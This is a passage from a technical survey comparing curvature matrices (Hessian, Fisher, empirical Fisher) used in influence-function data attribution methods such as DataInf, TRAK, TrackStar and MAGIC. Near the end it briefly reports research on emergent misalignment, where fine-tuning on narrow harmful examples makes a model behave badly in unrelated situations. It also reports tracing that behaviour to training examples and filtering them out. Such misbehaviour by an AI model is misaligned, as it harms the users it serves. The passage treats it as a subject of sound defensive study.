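| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Removing the badly fitted example shifts the parameters 20 times as far as removing the other example, and its score computed with $H$ is also 20 times as large. With $\tilde F$, its score is a twentieth of the other example's. The training gradient is proportional to the error, but the example's contribution to $\tilde F$ is proportional to the squared error, so the score here is inversely proportional to the error.

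$\tilde F$ approaches $F$ when the model is correct and data is plentiful. Kunstner and colleagues say that people often mistake this for a claim that the two matrices agree near any minimum. The two conditions are also hard to meet together. A simple model needs little data but is usually wrong. A large network may be able to represent the truth, but it can often fit its training examples almost perfectly, and then $\tilde F$ shrinks towards zero while the Hessian generally does not.

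In their training experiments, they multiplied each gradient step by the inverse of one matrix or the other. $\tilde F$ worked well on one classification data set, but on a small set of house prices it sometimes produced steps in nearly the opposite direction to those from $F$. Third parties have reimplemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher, so people who use such software may not realize that it computes $\tilde F$ instead of $F$.

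Kunstner and colleagues suggest another reading of the matrix, which we can write as

$$\tilde F=\operatorname{Cov}(g_i)+\nabla J\,\nabla J^\top .$$

At a stationary point the last term is zero, and $\tilde F$ is the covariance of the training gradients, which measures how much they differ from one another. They think this may explain why optimisers built on $\tilde F$ often work, since these take smaller steps in directions where the gradients are noisy. They suggest that the name "empirical Fisher" may be "a fateful historical misnomer".

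An influence function takes no noisy steps, so that defence doesn't apply. But dividing by the spread of the gradients can still help find related examples. If a gradient component varies widely across the training set, two examples that share it may have little else in common, and $\tilde F^{-1}$ reduces its weight. The result is a reasonable measure of similarity, though it no longer estimates the effect of removing an example.

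### DataInf: averaging the inverses

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, aimed at models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large model and trains only small matrices added to its layers. They justify replacing $H$ with gradient outer products by the identity that gives $F$ its two formulas. That identity averages over labels drawn from the model, but their matrix uses the actual labels, so it is $\tilde F$. They treat each layer separately and then exchange two operations, so that they invert first and average afterwards:

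$$\left(\frac1N\sum_ig_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\approx\frac1N\sum_i\left(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}=\frac1{N\lambda}\sum_i\left(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right).$$

Each inverse on the right is the Woodbury identity for a single gradient. A layer's contribution to the influence score is then

$$\frac1\lambda\left[g_q^\top g_m-\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(g_q^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_m)}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right].$$

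The formula contains only dot products, with no matrix to store and no iteration. The number of operations is proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters.

DataInf is inexact because the average of several inverses generally differs from the inverse of their average. In the three-parameter example, it gives $(1.2,0.4,1.2)$ instead of $(1,0,1)$, and the error can be much larger in high dimensions. DataInf starts from the rescaled dot product and reduces the contribution of each direction by some fraction. Within a layer, these fractions add up to less than 1, so DataInf can cut the contribution of at most one direction by half or more. The exact damped inverse cuts the contribution of every direction whose curvature is at least $\lambda$ by half or more. When the gradients point in many different directions, DataInf is close to the plain dot product.

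The empirical Fisher can still help if the gradients share one dominant direction. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of maths word problem. Of the 90 training examples ranked most helpful for a query, 26% were of the same type as the query when ranked by the dot product of gradients, and nearly 100% when ranked by DataInf, which uses the empirical Fisher. The training set was small and artificial, and finding problems of the same type is only a proxy for influence.

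On a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, they compared DataInf with the exact inverse of damped $\tilde F$, layer by layer. With the smallest LoRA matrices, the correlation with the exact scores was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. They ran LiSSA for ten steps, whereas Klochkov and Liu recommend 2,000 for Mistral. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew, as their error bound suggests, since it rises with the square of a layer's parameter count. On another task, scoring 4,500 examples took 13 seconds with DataInf and more than three hours with direct inversion. DataInf found wrong labels about as well as the exact scores did, and sometimes better. $\tilde F$ shrinks the scores of badly fitted examples, so inverting it more exactly need not help find them.

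*HyperINF* tests the same approximation on matrices built from random normal vectors and finds that DataInf's error grows with dimension. These vectors have no dominant direction, so the test is a hard one for DataInf. The paper's alternative treats the columns of a layer's gradient as independent samples from one distribution with mean zero. For a block with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, this leaves a matrix $A$ with $d$ rows and columns instead of $rd$. It inverts $A$ by Schulz's method, which repeats

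$$X_{t+1}=X_t(2I-AX_t).$$

If $A$ is the number 0.5 and the starting guess is 1, the next values are 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, which approach the inverse, 2. The paper reports that fewer than 20 steps are enough. The inversion is accurate, but the assumption about columns discards all curvature between them, and the method still uses the actual labels.

### TRAK: gradients of an output

Park and colleagues also use an average of outer products, but of gradients of a model output instead of the loss. For an example whose correct label has probability $p$, the output is the log-odds $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They multiply its gradient by a random matrix to compress it from $D$ numbers to $k$, and call the result $\phi$. With the compressed training gradients as the rows of $\Phi$, the score from one model is

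$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_m\,(1-p_m).$$

Since the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\nabla f$, the error $1-p_m$ appears in the score but not in the matrix. TRAK's matrix is therefore not strictly an empirical Fisher. For a classifier with two classes, the table shows the weight that each matrix gives to the product $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ of one example:

| Probability of the correct class | $F$ and $G$: $p(1-p)$ | $\tilde F$: $(1-p)^2$ | TRAK |
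| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 1 |

The logistic regression formula behind TRAK includes the weights $p(1-p)$, but Park and colleagues dropped them because the weights had little effect on the estimates. The resulting matrix resembles an unweighted Gauss-Newton matrix, and they note that the Gauss-Newton approximation is another way to motivate their score. Well-fitted examples keep their full weight, which avoids the problem in the regression example above. But the matrix no longer reflects how strongly each example's loss curves with the output.

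With more than two classes, TRAK treats the correct class against all the others as a single yes-or-no problem. Each example then contributes one output gradient, whereas $G$ combines the gradients of all the logits.

Random compression approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, but it blurs small differences between them. If $k$ is smaller than $N$, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is usually invertible without damping. Park and colleagues found that the scores can get worse if $k$ is too large. This may be because, with the undamped pseudoinverse, the scores between different training examples approach zero as $k$ approaches the number of examples.

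### TrackStar: mixing in the queries

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages that they had used to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, transforms each loss gradient $g$ into a shorter vector $c$ and compares directions:

$$c=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{g}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{c_q^\top c_m}{\lVert c_q\rVert\,\lVert c_m\rVert},\qquad R=wR_{\text{query}}+(1-w)R_{\text{train}} .$$

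1. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size, $\sqrt V$, which the optimiser already tracks during training. Doing this to both gradients is equivalent to inverting only the diagonal of an empirical Fisher.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix $P$.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R_{\text{train}}$ and $R_{\text{query}}$ contain outer products of compressed training gradients and compressed query gradients. To save computation, $R$ consists of 16 separate blocks.
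4. Divide the vector by its length.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe $R$ as a "mixed empirical Fisher" in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. $R$ includes the query gradients because the queries share a template, such as "is located in the following country". Without them, the top results often matched the template instead of the fact.

Suppose the first gradient component represents the template and the second represents the fact. Their mean squares are 100 and 1 in the queries, and both 1 in the training data. Without the query term, a passage that matches only the template scores 0.995 against the query gradient $(10,1)$, and one that matches only the fact scores 0.10. With $w=0.9$, the scores are 0.73 and 0.69. Chang and colleagues chose $w$ so that the queries determine roughly the 1,000 largest components. They used 0.90 for a set of Wikipedia sentences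 and 0.99 for the training corpus, whose longer passages have larger gradients.

This improves the search but moves the score further from an influence function. The queries are not part of the training loss, so $R_{\text{query}}$ does not estimate its curvature. A passage's score for one query also depends on which other queries the researcher included. Dividing each training gradient by its length discards its size. This keeps long passages with large gradients from dominating the results, much like the adjustment by Barshan and colleagues, but a passage can then get the same score as one with a tenth of its effect. In tests by Chang and colleagues, this normalisation improved retrieval more than any of the matrices did.

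The objection that $\tilde F$ vanishes is weaker for a model like this. Its average loss on new text was 1.77, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.17 for the next token, so its output errors were far from zero. But $\tilde F$ would equal $F$ only if the errors also matched the model's own probabilities.

Compression makes the search practical because each training gradient has to be computed only once for all future queries. Even so, the compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes. Sindlinger and colleagues, who tested TrackStar alongside K-FAC and plain gradient similarity, call TrackStar's matrix a "pseudo-Hessian".

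### A stable matrix that changes almost nothing

In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried several of these curvature matrices when tracing the output of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to the examples used to fine-tune them. The models had about 2 billion parameters, about 600 million of which were included in the influence calculation.

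The conjugate gradient solver kept running into negative curvature in $H$ and stopping early. The largest absolute influence score was 0.19 after 10 steps, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten most influential training examples after 10 steps were among the top ten after 160, so the ranking depended on when the solver stopped.

$G$ has no negative curvature, but the solver did not converge on its linear systems either. The remaining error did not fall reliably even with heavy damping, and each solve took much longer than with the other matrices. This is a failure of the solver and doesn't rule out $G$. Wang and colleagues solved such systems for GPT-2 by starting from EK-FAC and using it as a preconditioner.

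For $\tilde F$, they used 32 training examples and the Woodbury identity, which reduced the problem to 32 equations. By the usual numerical checks, the result was excellent:

- The relative error of the solution was about one in a million.
- The small matrix had a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) of 2.55, so it was easy to invert accurately.
- When they repeated the calculation with a different set of examples, the rank correlation between the two sets of influence scores was 0.993.

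But the cosine similarity between the query gradient before and after multiplication by the inverse was 0.987, so the multiplication hardly changed the gradient's direction. The 32 gradients used to build the matrix were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of −0.002, and spanned at most 32 of the 600 million dimensions. Outside that span, the inverse only divided the query gradient by $\lambda$. We would get a cosine of 0.987 if the 32 gradients accounted for about 3% of the query gradient's squared length and the inverse removed that part entirely.

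The stability therefore doesn't show that the matrix captured any curvature. The identity matrix would get a rank correlation of 1 on the same test, because it doesn't depend on the examples. The cosine alone doesn't show whether the matrix affected the rankings either. In so many dimensions, training gradients can be nearly perpendicular to the query, and then a small change in the query's direction can still reorder them. But different sets of examples would have changed the direction differently, and the rankings barely moved from one set to another.

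The small sample limits what we can conclude about $\tilde F$ in general. Yao and colleagues found that doubling the number of examples increased the captured part of the gradient by a factor of only about 1.3. If that rate continued, capturing half of the squared length would take more than 65,000 examples, whose uncompressed gradients would fill over 150 terabytes. TrackStar can use far more examples because it compresses the gradients before it builds the matrix. Replacing the actual labels with labels drawn from the model would not solve the problem, since 32 gradients would still span at most 32 directions. Kunstner and colleagues describe a separate problem, which remains however large the sample is.

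Yao and colleagues chose EK-FAC, which covers more directions from the same data. If the two small matrices for a layer each have rank 32, their Kronecker product has rank 1,024. The extra directions come from assuming that activations and output gradients are independent, so they are only as reliable as that assumption. In small test cases where they could compute the full target matrix, the cosine similarity between EK-FAC's results and the exact ones was at least 0.997. They did not compare the scores from any of these matrices with the results of retraining.

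## Tests against retraining and filtered data

Hong and colleagues computed influence scores with $H$ and with $F$ for the same networks and checked both against retraining. They also tested three simpler matrices that take less compute. The full series is $H$, $G$ (which equals $F$ for a classifier like theirs), $G$ without the curvature between layers (block $G$), EK-FAC and K-FAC, and each matrix after $H$ simplifies the one before it.

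The networks classified handwritten digits. To study the effect of training time, Hong and colleagues used a network with eight hidden layers of 16 tanh units each. It had only about 3,000 parameters, so they could compute $H$ in full and invert it directly. They trained it for 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data).

Matrices closer to $H$ generally gave a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS). $H$ scored at least as high as $G$, followed by block $G$, EK-FAC and K-FAC in that order. The table shows each simplification's percentage of the total drop in LDS from $H$ to K-FAC and of the total error in the matrix.

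| Simplification | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 | LDS loss, 1,000 | Matrix error, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 100 | Matrix error, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $H$ to $G$ | 71.6 | 19.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| $G$ to block $G$ | 13.1 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| Block $G$ to EK-FAC | −2.3 | 30.4 | 8.7 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 17.6 | 24.0 | 39.2 | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 |

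Replacing $H$ with $F$ accounted for most of the loss in LDS after 10 epochs but very little after 1,000. (The figures are shares of the loss, since each column adds up to 100, although Hong and colleagues describe the 71.6 as percentage points of LDS.) The five matrices also gave more similar results near convergence, so the total loss shrank, and the loss from using $F$ fell even faster than its share. Over the same period, the residual term $R$ became much smaller relative to $H$.

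Ignoring the curvature between layers caused the largest loss of accuracy after 1,000 epochs. ASTRA's advantage over EK-FAC did not show how much of EK-FAC's inaccuracy comes from this simplification, but in these small networks a substantial part did. The negative entry means that EK-FAC did slightly better after 10 epochs than block $G$, the matrix it approximates, so a closer approximation did not always help.

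Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the matrix error and most of the loss in attribution quality. Their figures support the claim about matrix error in five of the eight settings they tested. They don't support the claim about attribution quality, because the inaccurate eigenvalues never accounted for more than 46% of the LDS loss.

Depth and width had less regular effects. After 100 epochs, replacing $H$ with $G$ accounted for 12% of the LDS loss in networks with one hidden layer, 40% with four and 19% with eight. In networks with one hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 units, it accounted for 12%, 19% and 14% respectively. The replacement's share of the matrix error reached 9% in the 128-unit network.

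### How a small matrix error can cost so much

After 10 epochs, replacing $H$ with $G$ caused 3.5% of the matrix error but 71.6% of the LDS loss. The way Hong and colleagues measured matrix error helps explain how this can happen. They took a training gradient $v$, multiplied it by the inverse of the approximate matrix $\hat H$, multiplied the result by $H$, and checked how far it was from $v$:

$$\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v-v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

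Multiplying by $H$ gives steep directions more weight, whereas influence scores depend most on flat ones. Suppose the two matrices share an eigenvector, with curvature $h$ in $H$ and $\hat h$ in the approximation, and the training and query gradients both have a component of 1 along it. Along this eigenvector, the squared error before dividing by $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is $(h/\hat h-1)^2$, while the contribution to the score changes from $1/h$ to $1/\hat h$.

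| Curvature in $H$ | Curvature in the approximation | Squared error | Contribution to the score with $H$ | With the approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 81 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 100 | 50 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 | 4 | −100 | 100 |

The second row has by far the largest squared error but changes the score by only 0.9, while the last row has a twentieth of that error and changes the score by 200. $H$ can have negative eigenvalues and $G$ can't, so $G$ can produce errors like the one in the last row. A large matrix error can also leave the LDS unchanged. If an approximation understates every eigenvalue by a factor of ten, its squared error is 81 in every direction, but all scores grow by the same factor.

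This calculation shows that the two measures can disagree, but it does not show that flat or negative directions caused the result at 10 epochs. That result is surprising because the derivation of the formula with $H$ assumes that training has reached a minimum, yet $H$ had its largest advantage when training was furthest from one.

The lack of damping may have contributed to the advantage of $H$ after 10 epochs. Ten epochs took about 510 training steps. If the learning rate fell smoothly from 0.03 to zero, the step sizes added up to about 8. By the earlier formula for resumed training, the parameters would then shift by about 8 per unit of gradient along a direction with curvature 0.001, but the undamped inverse gives 1,000. Damping of about 1/8 would roughly correct this. It would also make the inverses of $H$ and $G$ more alike wherever both have curvature well below 1/8 in size. Hong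 and colleagues did not test damping, so the advantage of $H$ may be smaller in the damped formulas that most people use.

Hong and colleagues also didn't vary the cutoff of 0.0001 below which they ignored eigenvalues, and they warn that the LDS estimates are least precise early in training and in deep networks. They tested only one small data set and one type of network, and they caution that even the ranking of the methods may be different in larger models.

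### Following the training run

Quirke and colleagues tested four attribution methods on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on WikiText. They used 50 queries and retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints from training | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
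| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to each training example's weight, for one particular training run. It is a form of unrolled differentiation, the method that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used to derive influence functions without a unique minimum. MAGIC goes through the steps backwards. For plain gradient descent, this works as follows:

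1. Start after the last training step with the query gradient as the vector $p$.
2. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, take the dot product of $p$ with the example's share of the batch gradient, multiply it by the step size and add the result to the example's score.
3. Replace $p$ with $(I-\eta_tH_t)p$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss.
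4. Repeat until the first training step.

A single backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one query. The pass uses the Hessian with the actual labels rather than $F$, and it never inverts a matrix. The exact derivative depends on the curvature at every step of training, so the final $H$ alone isn't enough to compute it.

The backward pass needs the model's parameters at each step, and storing them all would take too much space. Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can store a number of states proportional to the square root of the number of steps and recompute the rest. For a run of 10,000 steps, that is on the order of 100 states.

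SOURCE, from a 2024 paper by Bae and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. The steps in a segment then add up to a simple formula, which for very small steps is the $(1-e^{-ht})/h$ from the discussion of resumed training. SOURCE therefore accounts for flat directions that have not had time to settle. It still needs an approximate curvature matrix for each checkpoint.

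The large gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC doesn't show how much a better curvature matrix would help. EK-FAC approximates $F$ and uses only the final model. A method with an exact inverse of $F$ or $H$ would still use only the final model. The comparison between EK-FAC and TrackStar doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature matrix either, because TrackStar compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used full gradients.

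MAGIC's LDS also depends on the retraining procedure. Bergson can set the loss of removed examples to zero without changing the order of the data or the makeup of the batches, so a retrained model differs from the original only because of the missing examples. An LDS of 0.98 would hardly be possible if each retraining also used a new random order. Hong and colleagues instead averaged over many random seeds, so LDS values from the two papers are not comparable.

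In a larger test of MAGIC, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity. They then removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most helpful for answering biosecurity questions and retrained the model. The loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random.

They advise using the method closest to full unrolled differentiation that time and computing power allow. However, MAGIC and SOURCE require access to the training run. Many developers of open-weight models publish only the final parameters, so outside researchers can use these methods only for their own fine-tuning. To study the original training data, they have to use a method that works with the final model.

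### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions for pretraining. They chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, removed the sentences that contained it from the training data, and trained one model on the full data and another on the rest. If only the model trained on the full data could handle a query, it had presumably learned how from the removed sentences. They measured precision at 10, which is how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the chosen pattern or facts.

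Sindlinger and colleagues used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each query paired a correct sentence with a similar incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked five million training sentences by influence on the correct sentence minus influence on the incorrect one.

They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and a version with no curvature. All three used compressed gradients scaled to unit length, so the main difference was the matrix. The table gives the precision at 10, in percent, for the model with the most training data.

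| Grammatical pattern | Queries | No curvature | TrackStar | K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexives ("hurt himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items ("not … anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC had the highest precision for all four patterns. The version without curvature was the weakest for three patterns but much better than TrackStar for questions. The differences for negative polarity items are uncertain because there were only 33 queries. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once.

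Curvature helped influence functions find these sentences, but BM25, a standard keyword search, did at least as well as K-FAC on two of the four patterns. It found reflexives with perfect precision and matched K-FAC on questions. It did worse on the other two patterns.

TrackStar had the highest precision on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but neither did well. The best precision was 35% for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. A sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. On Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one part. The results also included unhelpful short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to unit length, which means a different matrix would not necessarily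 fix the problem.

Some of the apparent misses may be correct, because many of the top sentences for grammatical queries contained a related pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Removing the sentences with a pattern shows that they matter as a group, but not how much each one matters or whether the remaining sentences also have an effect.

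EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction made little difference. In a test with 500,000 sentences per pattern, average precision was 56.1% with the correction and 55.9% without it. For a small set of queries, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.97. The choice of which gradients to compress affected the scores more. On the same queries, Sindlinger and colleagues also tried the method of Grosse and colleagues, which compresses the query gradients but not the training gradients. The rank correlation between its scores and those from compressed training gradients was between 0.20 and 0.75, even though both methods used a Kronecker-factored matrix. However, their precision at 10 differed by at most six percentage points.

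### Results that suggest the matrix matters less

Barshan and colleagues report in an appendix to RelatIF that in practice "the Fisher and Hessian return similar examples". They give no figures, and their experiments were a weak test. One used logistic regression and another used only the last layer of a network that classified surnames by language, and $H$ and $F$ are the same matrix in both cases. The third used a convolutional network with 24,234 parameters, where the matrices can differ, but a damping of 0.1 would have made them more alike.

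Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. According to Quirke and colleagues, Louis Jaburi and colleagues used Bergson in 2025 to trace this behaviour to particular training examples. Filtering the data with the resulting attribution scores reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as filtering it with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the results without curvature often matched those with EK-FAC. This kind of filtering needs only a rough separation between harmful and harmless examples, so two matrices can work equally well even if they rank the harmful examples differently.

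*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plain dot product can work better than methods that approximate the inverse Hessian. In a logistic regression trained on 150 artificial data points, ten of them mislabelled, influence scores and dot products were almost perfectly correlated. The second test used a small neural network trained on 200 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them mislabelled. There, the dot product with the gradient of the validation loss separated the mislabelled points from the others, but the influence scores did not.

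Yang and colleagues think an inaccurate inverse was the likely cause, but negative curvature could have the same effect even with an exact inverse. In either case, the test concerns whether an example is helpful or harmful, not how much the model would change without it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the dot product may not give the exact influence. They warn that it can also fail in undertrained models, because the gradients are noisy and the validation gradient may not point in a useful direction.

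### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix altogether. They consider many sets of parameters near the trained model $\theta^\star$ and give each one a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\sum_iL(z_i,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2\right).$$

Parameters with a low training loss are more likely, and the second term keeps them close to the trained model. The Bayesian influence of a training example is the derivative of the average query loss with respect to the example's weight. It equals minus the covariance between the two losses:

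$$\frac{d}{d\beta_m}\,\mathbb E\big[L(z_q,\theta)\big]=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,L(z_q,\theta)\big),$$

where $\beta_m$ is the weight of example $m$ in the sum, normally 1. Raising this weight makes parameters with a high loss on the example less likely. If the query loss also tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls. A positive covariance therefore marks a helpful example.

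To see the connection with $H$, suppose that the training loss is a parabola with its minimum at $\theta^\star$ and that the losses on the two examples are nearly linear. The parameters then have the covariance matrix $(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,L(z_q,\theta)\big)\approx\frac1N\,g_q^\top\left(H+\frac\gamma NI\right)^{-1}g_m .$$

This is the usual estimate of the effect of removing an example, with damping of $\gamma/N$. The matrix is $H$ instead of $F$ because the training loss uses the actual labels. In the first section's two-parameter example, suppose the summed loss has curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Without damping, the parameters would have variances of 0.1 and 10, and the covariance for example B would be 5, the same as its influence score. For a real network, the covariance also reflects how the loss differs from a quadratic.

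Kreer and colleagues sample parameters by taking small gradient steps and adding random noise to each. After each sample, they compute the losses of all the training examples and queries they want to compare. In retraining experiments, their scores matched the best approximations of classical influence functions and often did better than strong baselines. They describe their results on predicting retraining as state of the art. Their method differs from EK-FAC in several ways besides the choice of $H$ or $F$, such as including the curvature between layers and being able to cover every type of layer, so these experiments don't directly test $H$ against $F$.

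Kreer and colleagues' method needs no initial fitting, but each sample requires a forward pass over all the examples. With 1,000 samples, scoring ten million passages would take ten billion forward passes. EK-FAC would need the fitting plus ten million gradients for a whole batch of queries. Kreer and colleagues therefore recommend EK-FAC for large searches with many queries. They recommend their own method for a few queries, or for finding which individual tokens influence one another, because the same samples give the scores for all pairs of tokens.

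Taking more samples reduces the random error, which isn't true of the errors caused by EK-FAC's assumptions. But sampling from the right distribution is hard for neural networks, and the usual guarantees may not hold, so the scores can be biased. The user also has to choose $\gamma$ and a temperature that controls how widely the samples spread. Both are part of the score's definition, much like the damping in the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

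### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how long the models had trained. In the small networks, using $F$ reduced accuracy most after 10 epochs, and Yang and colleagues similarly warn about the dot product in undertrained models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained their language models for a single epoch, so the difference between $H$ and $F$ could matter in those models. But K-FAC, TrackStar and the dot product all leave out $R$, so their comparison provides no evidence about its effect. None of the language-model tests above computed scores with both $H$ and $F$.

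TrackStar's mixed results probably have more to do with the task. Its matrix downweights whatever the queries share, which helps when they share a sentence template, as in the factual test. In a grammatical test, the queries share the pattern the researcher is looking for, which may explain why TrackStar did worse on questions than the version with no curvature.

The yardstick matters as well. Precision at 10 depends only on the top of the ranking, while the LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples. Suppose a training set has 1,617 examples, as in the digit experiments. Ten of them have a score of 10, and the rest have scores of 1 or −1. A method that gets the top ten exactly right but guesses all the other signs at random would have a precision at 10 of 100%. For random halves of the data, the correlation between its summed scores and the true sums would be only about

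$$\frac{10\times10^2}{10\times10^2+1607\times1^2}\approx0.38.$$

The same difference may explain why correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues improved the LDS for the digit networks but hardly changed which sentences ranked highest in the language models. Another possible reason is that Sindlinger and colleagues used a damping of a tenth of the average eigenvalue, which makes errors in the smallest eigenvalues matter less, while Hong and colleagues used none.
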